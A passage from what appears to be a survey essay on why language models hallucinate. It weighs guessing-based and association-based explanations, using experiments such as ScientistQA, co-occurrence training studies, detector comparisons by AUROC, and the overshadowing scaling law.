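Another objection is that the assumptions are unrealistic. Real documents contain many connected facts, some of them false, and people don't ask about subjects in proportion to how often text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues answer that more realistic conditions, such as errors in the data, should make hallucination more common, so the minimum would still hold. But Kalai and Vempala had conceded that real-world conditions might lower the minimum, for example if models hallucinate less when documents contain several facts. Without measurements, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

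Kalai and colleagues want to add penalties for wrong guesses to existing tests, rather than rely on search engines or separate tests for hallucination. They argue that even when a model has a search engine, ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They also doubt that a few specialised tests can outweigh the many prominent ones that reward guessing.

### Errors on facts seen many times

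The two views differ most clearly on facts that a model has seen repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala state that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors on such facts. Their example is references to books and articles, since most titles appear in several places, such as their authors' web pages and publication indexes. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations.

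The trivia results point to the same gap. BLOOM-176B was wrong on up to 45% of questions with about 10,000 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of such documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, but that would still leave thousands that state the typical fact. The Llama models' errors about senators' education raise a similar problem, since the correct school was often in C4.

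Some errors occur even when the information is in the prompt. *HALoGEN* examined 100 false statements in summaries by the better-performing models it tested, and 83% came from misreading the source text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, because a model could in principle check its summary against the text.

None of this refutes the theorem, which sets a minimum and allows for other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity, since a model must also store a vast number of other facts. On the association view, the cause is a more frequent pairing. Weakening that pairing, as in the hypothetical case of Toronto and Ottawa, would help show which explanation is right.

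## Does association cause the error or only accompany it?

Both views predict more errors on rare facts, so counts of training documents can't settle whether a frequent pairing causes an error.

Two kinds of test can show whether association causes the error or only accompanies it. Researchers can check for errors on facts the model has demonstrably learned, where it shouldn't need to guess. They can also change an association, through the prompt or the training data, and measure whether the answer changes too.

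### Errors on facts that the model knows

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one of them out. One description fits the physicists Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the added fact is that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

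The model sees the two names and has to choose one. In separate conversations, it also answers two yes-or-no questions, called *probes*, in this case whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. A model that gets both probes right and still chooses Einstein has apparently failed to use facts it can recall.

Hu and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, without web access. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%.

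| Model and reasoning effort | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles in the prompt | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
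| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |

In six of the eight configurations, the model had answered both probes correctly for more than half of its errors. It had failed both probes for at most 5.5% of them. Ignorance of both facts therefore explains very few of these errors.

A yes-or-no probe is easy to guess, though, so two right answers don't prove that the model knew both facts. If a model guesses at random whenever it lacks a fact, then for each question where it knows one fact and guesses the other wrong, there should be about one where it guesses right and appears to know both. If it also chooses the wrong scientist equally often in both cases, lucky guesses would account for about 18 of the 74 errors that Gemini made at high effort with both probes right, and could account for all 66 of Claude's. This estimate is rough,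 because models may guess better or worse than chance, but it makes Gemini's errors the stronger evidence.

A model that knows both facts may still fail to use them for reasons other than association. It has to recall a fact about each person and compare the two, and more reasoning effort cut the error rates of Claude and DeepSeek by roughly three quarters. Errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included the profiles, so association seldom overrode a fact the model had been given.

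Hu and colleagues also found that models erred more often when they had missed the probe that rules out the wrong scientist than when they had missed the other one. They take this as support for the association view. But a careful reasoner with no misleading associations would show the same difference, because knowing that Einstein won the prize rules him out and settles the question, while knowing that Witten didn't win it leaves both candidates possible.

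Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that models favor particular pairings, such as a scientist and an award. All eight configurations failed the same ten questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Shared associations or faulty questions could explain these failures. The training data is not public, so nobody has counted the pairings that supposedly caused the errors.

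### Everyday questions and the car wash

Sometimes the question contains all the information the model needs to answer it. In one example from Hu and colleagues, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In text, short distances are usually associated with walking, and this association seems to outweigh the purpose of the trip.

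The researchers built 500 two-option questions of this kind, starting from pairs of words that people associate. In one, a mechanic needs to try a new key in a mower's fuel cap, and the user can either drive the mower to the repair bay or walk there without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly in 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%.

Weak reasoning can explain these errors, though missing encyclopedic facts can't. A model that doesn't work out why the mechanic needs the mower may default to the more usual option. Some of the questions also have debatable answers. One asks whether to give a payroll office an original toll receipt or a copy, when the office only scans receipts and the toll agency needs the original for a refund. The expected answer is the copy, but an employee could hand over the original and take it back after the scan.

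### A theorem about frequent shortcuts

Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a frequent association will lead a model to the wrong answer. They treat answering as two steps, in which the model picks out a cue in the prompt and then retrieves a type of problem that goes with it. In the car wash question, the distance is a cue for choosing how to travel, and the words "car wash" are a cue for bringing the car. They prove that if the misleading combination of cue and problem was more common in training than the correct one, the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

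The theorem requires each combination to lead to its own answer, and the misleading one to do so at least as confidently as the correct one. It also assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The question mentions that the person never won a Nobel Prize precisely to shift the balance from Einstein to Witten. Such details usually do shift it, since even the weakest configuration answered 63% of the questions correctly.

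Hu and colleagues reply that the assumption applies where the model has rarely seen the two cues together, and so hasn't learned which one matters when both appear. A model that has learned this can use the prompt and may avoid the error.

They also prove a version in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any combination by at most B. The misleading combinations still outweigh the correct ones if they were more than B² times as common in training. If B is 3, for example, they must be more than nine times as common. This answers the objection in principle, but nobody has measured B or the relevant frequencies for these models, so the theorem can't yet predict which questions a model will get wrong.

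### Familiar conclusions that do not follow

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) also tested questions that require no outside facts, using models that are now old. A model read a premise and a conclusion and had to decide whether the conclusion followed. It could answer "neutral" instead of yes or no.

The researchers replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the conclusion almost never followed. For example, the premise that George Bush lived in Texas does not imply the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. They separately asked each model whether the conclusion was true. Each model was about twice as likely to wrongly label a conclusion as following from the premise when it also labeled that conclusion true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B).

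A model might have misread the task and judged whether the conclusion was true in general. But telling models to ignore what they already knew made little difference.

In another test, McKenna and colleagues swapped the names in valid inferences for other names of the same type, which leaves the logic unchanged. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the inferences with the original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. Frequent exposure to a name in training apparently made it harder for the model to reason about that name in a new context.

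The researchers then replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", so that models could no longer recall statements about them. The models now relied more on how common the verb phrases were. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the premise's phrase was rarer than the conclusion's. Relative frequency is often a useful clue, because specific words tend to be rarer than the general words they imply, as with "sprint" and "run".

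These results are hard to explain with the grading argument, because LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training that could have rewarded guessing. They also show that what a model read in training can override the text in its prompt. But the recalled conclusions were often true, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a model comes to state a false fact.

### Keeping or removing the words behind an error

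Changing the prompt can test whether particular words cause an error. Sun and colleagues, who traced errors to trigger words, use pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure the association between a trigger in the prompt and an output in the response.

The words in a trigger don't have to be next to each other. In a simplified form of the theory, the associations of all the triggers in a prompt add up, and the model makes an error when the total for the false output exceeds the total for the true one. In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete a name beginning with "El" for a successful singer born in New York. It wrote Elton John, who is English, instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding to the prompt that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

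The theory treats guessing as a special case. If neither the true nor the false output is strongly associated with the prompt, as with a fact that appears only once in training, the model picks between them by chance. If the false output has a much stronger association, the model errs with confidence. Sun and colleagues place overshadowing, in which a frequent fact displaces a rarer one that shares part of its wording, in this second group. Because the theory covers both guessing and strong false associations, finding that it fits an error doesn't favour either explanation.

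One experiment tested whether a trigger is enough to reproduce an error. The researchers kept half of the words in each prompt and replaced the rest in four ways, one of which used random words. Llama 70B repeated the original error 46.5% of the time with words selected by their method, compared with 19.8% with words selected by the best standard method of finding important words. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

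OLMo's rate varied from 17% for biographies to 76% for numerical questions. Half of a question's words can keep most of its meaning, so some of these repeated errors may be guesses that the model makes whenever it sees the same name.

Tong and colleagues tested the reverse, whether an error depends on a particular word. They used ScientistQA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B had answered both probes correctly. Blanking out unrelated words shifted the model's preference between the two scientists by less than 0.04, while blanking out a clue of the same length shifted it by 0.45 to 0.50. The effect therefore didn't come merely from damaging the prompt.

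Associations were about as strong for right answers (0.319) as for wrong ones (0.337), measured by how often the model mentioned a clue when describing each scientist. Strong associations are therefore a normal part of how the model answers, and weakening all of them would also remove support for right answers.

In a further test, Tong and colleagues took 91 wrong answers for which one word in the question strongly favoured the wrong scientist and another strongly favoured the right one. They blanked out one or both words and had the model answer ten times.

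| Words blanked out | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| Word favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Unrelated words of the same length | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| Word favouring the right scientist | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both words | 25.9% | 70.5% |

The misleading word was clearly causing some of the errors, since removing it helped and removing unrelated words didn't. But the model still chose the right scientist only about half the time. With two candidates, almost any shift away from the wrong one raises the score of the right one, so we can't tell from this test whether the model recovered the fact or only guessed more evenly between the two.

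The model also gave the right answer in 38% of the repeated attempts before any change, so it was not consistently wrong in these cases. The 91 cases came from questions with strong opposing clues, so the improvement for a typical error would probably be smaller than 14.5 points.

### Changing which names appear together in training

To show that co-occurrence produced an association, researchers have to change the training data or estimate what such a change would do. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, because retraining is expensive. They asked, for example, how BERT's answers about Barack Obama would change if Chicago were no longer the city that appeared with him most often.

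They first drew a diagram of which factors they believed influenced which others. They then compared similar cases, such as the most and second most frequent partners of the same subject in the same sentence, while adjusting for the size of the counts. The table gives the estimated increase in how often a model chose an answer.

| Property of the answer | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Appears most often with the subject | 18.5 points | 19.8 points |
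| Appears most often in that type of sentence | 12.4 points | 9.3 points |
| Appeared in the identical sentence | 3.0 points | 4.1 points |

The term that appears most frequently with a subject is often also the right answer, so Elazar and colleagues added sentences that keep the subject but change the relation, such as "Safari was sold to" alongside "Safari is a product of". A model that answers "Apple" to both is probably ignoring the relation.

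Elazar and colleagues accept that guessing from co-occurrence is reasonable when a fact is missing, since Enrico Fermi's Italian name is a fair reason to guess that he was born in Rome. They argue that the models had no need to guess, because the facts came from Wikipedia, which was part of the training data. This argument applies to the original sentences but not to the altered ones, many of which have no true answer for the model to recall. The estimates also depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers, which they describe as strong and untestable.

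Tong and colleagues changed the training data directly, on a small scale. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person to one of two institutions, and the rest stated a neutral fact. At the lowest of five exposure levels, each institution appeared in 2 of a person's 40 sentences. At the highest, one appeared in 28 and the other in 2. The counts were reversed for the other person in the pair.

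Within each pair, both people therefore appeared equally often, as did both institutions, and only the pairings between people and institutions differed. Most research on invented functions in code does not separate co-occurrence from overall frequency in this way.

The researchers trained the last four layers of three small models on these sentences. They then gave each model the two people's biographies and asked which person matched a description. Both biographies included the institution named in the question, so the answer depended on other facts. The researchers measured how much more strongly a model favoured the wrong person when the question named the institution that had often appeared with that person in training than when it named the other institution. The scores are differences in average log-probability per token, and the slope is the fitted increase from the lowest level to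 the highest.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 0.25 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.75 | Level 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

Each model went through the experiment three times, and the slope was positive in all nine runs. This is good evidence that co-occurrence can change a model's preference, even when the prompt contains the facts needed for the right answer.

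The size of the effect is less certain. It was ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama, and a shift in preference changes the answer only if the two candidates are close enough. The experiment also added a little training to finished models, so the effect may differ when a model learns from scratch. Tong and colleagues did not vary how often the models had read the deciding facts, so the experiment does not show whether a strong association still misleads a model that knows those facts well.

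### Where networks store associations

If researchers knew where a network stores its associations, they could weaken them without retraining the network. In a transformer, attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text, and feed-forward layers then process each position separately. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found that feed-forward layers tend to learn simple associations, while attention layers learn to use the context.

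Researchers trained a small transformer on sequences in which a trigger word was usually followed, equally often, by either a word the model could work out from earlier in the sequence or a filler word that was the same in every sequence. The full model learned to predict the filler about half the time. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the word from the context a probability of about 98%.

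Researchers saw a similar change in Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, when they simplified some of its feed-forward weights. The original model continued "Madrid is located in" with "the" 50% of the time and with "Spain" only 8%. After the weights were simplified, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. The original model could evidently produce the fact, but a common phrase was more likely.

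This is quite different from a confabulation, since "the" can begin a true statement. Adding "the country of" to the prompt also produced "Spain" without changing the model. The associations in this study depend mainly on the last word, so they are much simpler than an association between a person and a city.

Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers also store factual knowledge, so weakening them may remove facts as well as misleading associations. On a test of school mathematics, simplifying these layers raised the accuracy of Phi-3, another small model, from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

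The order in which models learn things may matter as much as where they store them. Pythia-1B began to predict "the" after about ten training steps and "Spain" only later. Sun and colleagues explain this with an analysis of a simplified transformer, in which frequent triggers change the weights more during training. A rare fact may therefore remain weakly learned while it competes with an association that the model learned early and has strengthened ever since.

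## Are these errors more confident and harder to detect?

If a strong association can outweigh a weakly learned fact, the resulting error should come with high confidence. Evidence from captioning is mixed. Vision models usually repeated the same wrong leg count, but they assigned low probabilities to the absent objects they named in longer descriptions. Most methods of catching hallucinations rely on signs of uncertainty, so confident errors would be harder to detect.

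### How detectors work

A detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. The cheapest detectors use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, often summarised as *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | tokens so far) ]

N is the number of tokens in the answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If each has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, so higher perplexity means lower confidence.

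Other detectors measure agreement across repeated samples, as semantic entropy does. A third approach uses the network's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Researchers label a set of answers as right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell them apart from the hidden states. (Hu and colleagues used "probe" for a yes-or-no question. From here on it means a classifier.)

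Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

When a model repeats the same error in every sample, there is no disagreement between samples to measure. The wrong answer usually has a high probability too, since a less probable answer would rarely turn up every time. Only a probe has much chance of catching the error, and only if the model's hidden states differ from its hidden states when it answers correctly.

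### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse detectors perform when a model repeats the same error. They took each model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and drew 15 more at random. If the original answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested detectors on sets with equal numbers of self-consistent and varying errors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

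| Detector | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is expected, because Tan and colleagues chose errors on which the model's answers agreed. Scores below 0.5 mean that right answers varied more than these wrong ones. The results for probability and probes are more informative because the selection used neither. Probes lost accuracy but stayed well above chance.

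Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. It could be a misconception common in the training data, or a bias from later training. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. An association widespread in public text should mislead both models, so the low overlap is some evidence against such associations being the main cause, although the larger Llama model may have known more of the answers.

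### A surname that predicts a birthplace

Testing whether association makes errors harder to detect requires varying its strength while holding everything else fixed. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, did this with 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and an employer's city. They trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of about 10,000 of these people, using 50 different sentence templates for each person, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of them. They used the other 10,000 people for testing.

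A number called ρ (rho) set how strongly a person's surname predicted their attribute, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, the person had the attribute assigned to their surname; otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random from all possible values. Every training sentence was true of the person it described, so false training data can't explain any of the errors.

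Wang and colleagues then asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of new people made by changing the middle names. They tested whether detectors could tell the two sets of answers apart. The detectors included perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention-based score and a probe.

Some detectors did well when ρ was 0, but all of them got worse as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were of little use. The models also became more likely to give a new person the birthplace assigned to their surname. The same happened with SmolLM2-1.7B, a language model trained on ordinary text, after further training on a mixture of the invented profiles and web pages.

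The association didn't have to involve names. Another version linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity separated the two sets almost perfectly without this link, but failed badly when the link was strong.

This is good evidence that association can hide a model's ignorance, but the test differs from ordinary error detection. An invented person with an altered middle name has no true birthplace, so Wang and colleagues counted every answer about one as a hallucination. The detectors therefore had to recognise unfamiliar people rather than false answers. For real people whose surnames predict their birthplaces, most such answers would be right.

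### Good calibration without detection

Suppose a model has learned the birth cities of 1,000 people and gives them with 100% confidence. Its only information about another 1,000 people is their surnames. Each person's birth city is the one associated with their surname with probability ρ = 0.9, and is otherwise chosen at random from ten cities. The random choice sometimes lands on the associated city, so that city is correct with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.91. If the model always names it, the answer will be right for about 910 of the second group and wrong for about 90.

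All 1,000 of those guesses have a confidence of 91%, and 91% of them are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But the 90 wrong guesses have the same confidence as the 910 right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

| ρ | Confidence in each guess | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | AUROC over all 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 900 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 550 | 450 | 0.82 |
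| 0.9 | 91% | 910 | 90 | 0.76 |

When ρ is 0, a user who rejects every answer below 50% confidence catches all 900 errors and loses only 100 lucky guesses. When ρ is 0.9, the same rule catches none. Raising the threshold to 95% would catch all 90 errors, but would also reject about ten right answers for every wrong one. It would work only if the model were reliably more than 95% confident about the people it has learned about. The falling scores in the experiment suggest that confidence in real models doesn't separate these people so neatly from the rest.

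The strong association reduced errors from 900 to 90 but made each one harder to find. It also complicates the confidence test introduced with the two explanations. These errors are guesses about facts the model never learned, which fits the guessing view, but they are also confident and stable, as expected under the association view. High confidence alone therefore can't show that an association overrode something the model knew.

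Calibration also depends on which questions people ask. If a test contained only people whose birthplaces don't match their surnames, the same model would still answer about unknown people with 91% confidence and would be wrong every time.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer. Wang and colleagues added training examples in which the answer to a question about an unfamiliar person was "I don't know". They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown people with similar names.

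As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training suppressed the models' recall of facts. In their detailed results, the models gave almost no wrong answers about known people, and nearly all the lost accuracy came from saying "I don't know" when they should have answered.

The surname association made it harder for the models to distinguish remembering a birthplace from inferring it, and they then declined the wrong questions. It didn't replace facts they had learned, so the fall in accuracy supports the association view less than it seems to. Learning to say "I don't know" about one attribute also barely affected answers about the others.

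### Why a model that generalises hides its guesses

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that this problem is hard to avoid. In their simplified setting, each question is a random point on a sphere and each answer is +1 or −1. In some regions, which together cover about a fraction ρ of the sphere, the location predicts the answer 99% of the time. Everywhere else both answers are equally likely, so a model can answer reliably only by memorising the answer for each point.

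The model is a form of *kernel regression*, which predicts the answer at a new point from the answers at similar training points. Its output lies near +1 or −1 when it is sure and near 0 when it is not. The detector treats an output as a hallucination if its size falls below a fixed threshold. What happens next depends on how the model balances memory against generalisation:

- A model with a penalty on complicated solutions learns the predictable regions and ignores the coin tosses. It is unsure even about training examples in the unpredictable regions, so the detector rejects facts that the model has seen.
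- A model that responds only to points almost identical to its training examples memorises everything. Its output for new points is 0, which makes detection easy, but it has learned nothing general.
- A model can also memorise every training example and still predict well elsewhere, a combination known as *benign overfitting*. With enough data, its output for a new point in a predictable region approaches 0.98 in size, so any threshold below 0.98 lets the answer through.

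The average answer in such a region is 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01). As in the birthplace example, a threshold above 0.98 could in principle separate new points from memorised ones, whose outputs are exactly +1 or −1, but the margin is very small.

The argument explains the experiment well, but it makes strong assumptions: that questions are spread evenly over the sphere, that there are only two answers, and that the dataset is large enough for the limiting results to hold. Neural networks behave like kernel regression only when they are extremely wide and training changes their weights very little, and it's unclear how closely a working language model fits that description. The theorem also covers only the model's output. A network could give the same confident answer to a familiar and an unfamiliar question while its hidden states differ, so the proof doesn't rule out a successful probe of those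 states.

### Tests on GPT-5 and other large models

Nobody can set ρ in a finished commercial model. For GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia instead. They asked each model the short factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how far the Wikipedia articles mentioning the things in the question overlapped with those mentioning the things in the answer:

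overlap = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

In the invented collection from the first section, "beach" and "surfboard" would have an overlap score of 20/(100 + 50 − 20), or about 0.15. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by overlap. In groups with more overlap, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often.

Those groups contained all of a model's answers, right and wrong. Models are usually more accurate when a subject and its answer often appear together, so some of the extra confidence may have been justified. Overlap can reflect either a misleading association or a well-documented fact. Wikipedia is also only part of these models' training data.

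The detection results are stronger evidence, because the detectors had to separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. For the two smaller models, whose internals are open, every detector did worse as overlap rose. Most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how hard such cases are to interpret. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlapped more with the wrong society (0.0785) than with the right one (0.0099). Wang and colleagues infer that Adve's profession influenced the answer more than her identity did. But her name also overlapped slightly more with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the model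 may have had little useful information beyond her profession.

Other research confirms that models can be confidently wrong about facts they know. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports cases in which a model could produce the right answer but gave a wrong one with high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) calls such errors "certainty misalignment" and separates them from confident errors made because the model lacks the right answer. The surname guesses are of the second kind. Detectors that use confidence will struggle with both kinds, but only certainty misalignment could show that an association overrode what the model knew.

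### How existing detectors do on confabulations

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods of detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and reported results separately for their three types of error. Here "confabulation" has their narrow sense of an answer that is wrong and free of doubt under every rewording. The table gives the average share of errors missed by the seven detectors that estimate uncertainty.

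| Type of error | Missed, if every instruction demands an answer | Missed, if one instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors worked on the same original questions in both cases, and allowing "I don't know" changed only the labels. They missed an average of 50.4% of the few confabulations that remained, but results varied greatly between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. The miss rate also doesn't account for false alarms, since a detector that rejected every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

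In Kim and colleagues' tests, detectors based on hidden states caught the most confabulations, and those based on the wording of the answer caught the fewest. This is more encouraging than Wang and colleagues' results with probes, but Kim and colleagues did not sort errors by association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) does, and reports that when a hallucination came from a learned association, the hidden states largely overlapped with those for true answers, and standard detectors failed. The paper argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, regardless of whether the answer is true. If so, a probe can catch a confabulation that isn't based on a learned association but will tend to miss one based on a strong association.

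Detecting an error also does little to correct it. The methods based on uncertainty corrected only 2% to 4% of the confabulations they flagged, compared with about 30% of the semantic illusions. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations.

### Removing the misleading words

Tong and colleagues designed a detector for errors in which a misleading association competes with a fact the model has learned. Given the model's answer and one alternative, the detector blanks out two words of the question at a time and measures how much each change shifts the model's preference between the two answers. It then deletes the most influential pair and repeats the process on the remaining words. A classifier uses these shifts and the model's hidden states to predict whether the original answer was right.

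In the question about Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, if the record label led the model to choose Clapton, deleting the label should shift its preference to Stewart, because the clue about the All-Stars remains. If the model had chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, deleting that clue should leave it with no clear preference, because the label fits both men.

On ScientistQA questions for which Llama 3.1 8B knew the relevant facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910, while three methods based on repeated samples scored between 0.518 and 0.593. The detector's score fell to 0.794 on the full set of ScientistQA questions, which included those for which the model lacked the facts. On questions for which the models knew the facts, the detector scored 0.822 for a Mistral model and 0.861 for a Qwen model.

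Much of that success is possible without removing words. A classifier that used only the hidden states for the two candidate answers, with the question intact, scored 0.894 on Llama. Removing words helped more when Tong and colleagues trained the detector on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, raising the score from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. Most real questions don't come with an alternative answer to compare. Without one, the detector scored 0.866 on the known-fact questions for Llama but only 0.758 for Qwen.

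It is also unclear whether the detector works by finding misleading associations. Tong and colleagues sorted the errors on each benchmark by apparent cause. On TriviaQA, they attributed only 11% of Llama's errors to distraction by the context, yet the detector scored 0.949. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they attributed 47% to distraction, and the detector scored 0.747. They suggest that mathematical errors involve many steps rather than a few misleading words. Even so, if the detector mainly responded to distraction, we would expect it to do worse on TriviaQA than on GSM8K.

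Tong and colleagues also show that a probe can easily look better than it is. One probe scored 0.730 when no scientist appeared in both its training and test questions, but 0.904 when the same scientists could appear in both. The probe had probably learned about particular scientists instead of a general sign of error.

These results give some reason to be less pessimistic than Wang and colleagues. When a model knows the fact, its hidden states or its response to a changed question can contain traces of the right answer, even if repeated samples don't. The surname guesses are harder to detect because the model doesn't know the right answer. Blanking out the surname might show that they are guesses, since confidence should then fall more for unknown people than for people the model can still identify. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of detector, and even if it identified the guesses,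 it couldn't separate the 90 wrong ones from the 910 right ones.

That requires information from outside the model. Tan and colleagues got some of it by training a probe on a second language model's hidden states as it read the first model's answer. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's hidden states raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. But a second model that had learned the same surname pattern would probably accept the same guesses. Reference text doesn't have this weakness. When Tong and colleagues gave a fact-checking program the scientists' profiles and had it compare the two candidate answers, it scored 0.987 on the full set of ScientistQA questions, compared with 0.794 for their own detector.

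## Do these errors shrink as models grow?

Larger models store more facts but are trained on the same skewed data. Studies of how size affects their errors variously measure how often a model is wrong, what share of its errors follow an association in that data, and how confident it is in the errors that remain. As models grow, one of these measures can fall while another rises.

### Fewer errors, but more of them associated

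Suppose a small model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and 40% of those errors follow a learned association. A larger model gets 10% wrong, but 60% of its errors follow a learned association.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 20% of answers | 10% of answers |
| Associated share of errors | 40% | 60% |
| Associated errors | 8% of answers | 6% of answers |
| Other errors | 12% of answers | 4% of answers |

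Total errors have halved, while errors caused by association have fallen by only a quarter. Association therefore causes a larger share of the remaining errors, and someone who examined only those errors might conclude that the problem had grown.

If a detector catches three quarters of the other errors but only a quarter of the associated ones, because the model states those more confidently, the errors that reach the user fall from 9% of answers to 5.25%, and the associated share rises from 67% to 86%.

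Results on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists are similar. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning made errors on facts it apparently knew in about 20% of questions, compared with only 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, although such errors made up a larger share of Gemini's total errors. However, the two models differ in much more than size, and not all such errors come from association.

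### The law of overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that these association errors get worse as models grow. In overshadowing, a model asked about a rare fact gives the answer to a more common, similarly worded one, ignoring the words that distinguish the two. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, an author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay.

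They measure the effect with a relative hallucination rate:

R = P(frequent answer | rarer question) / P(frequent answer | frequent question)

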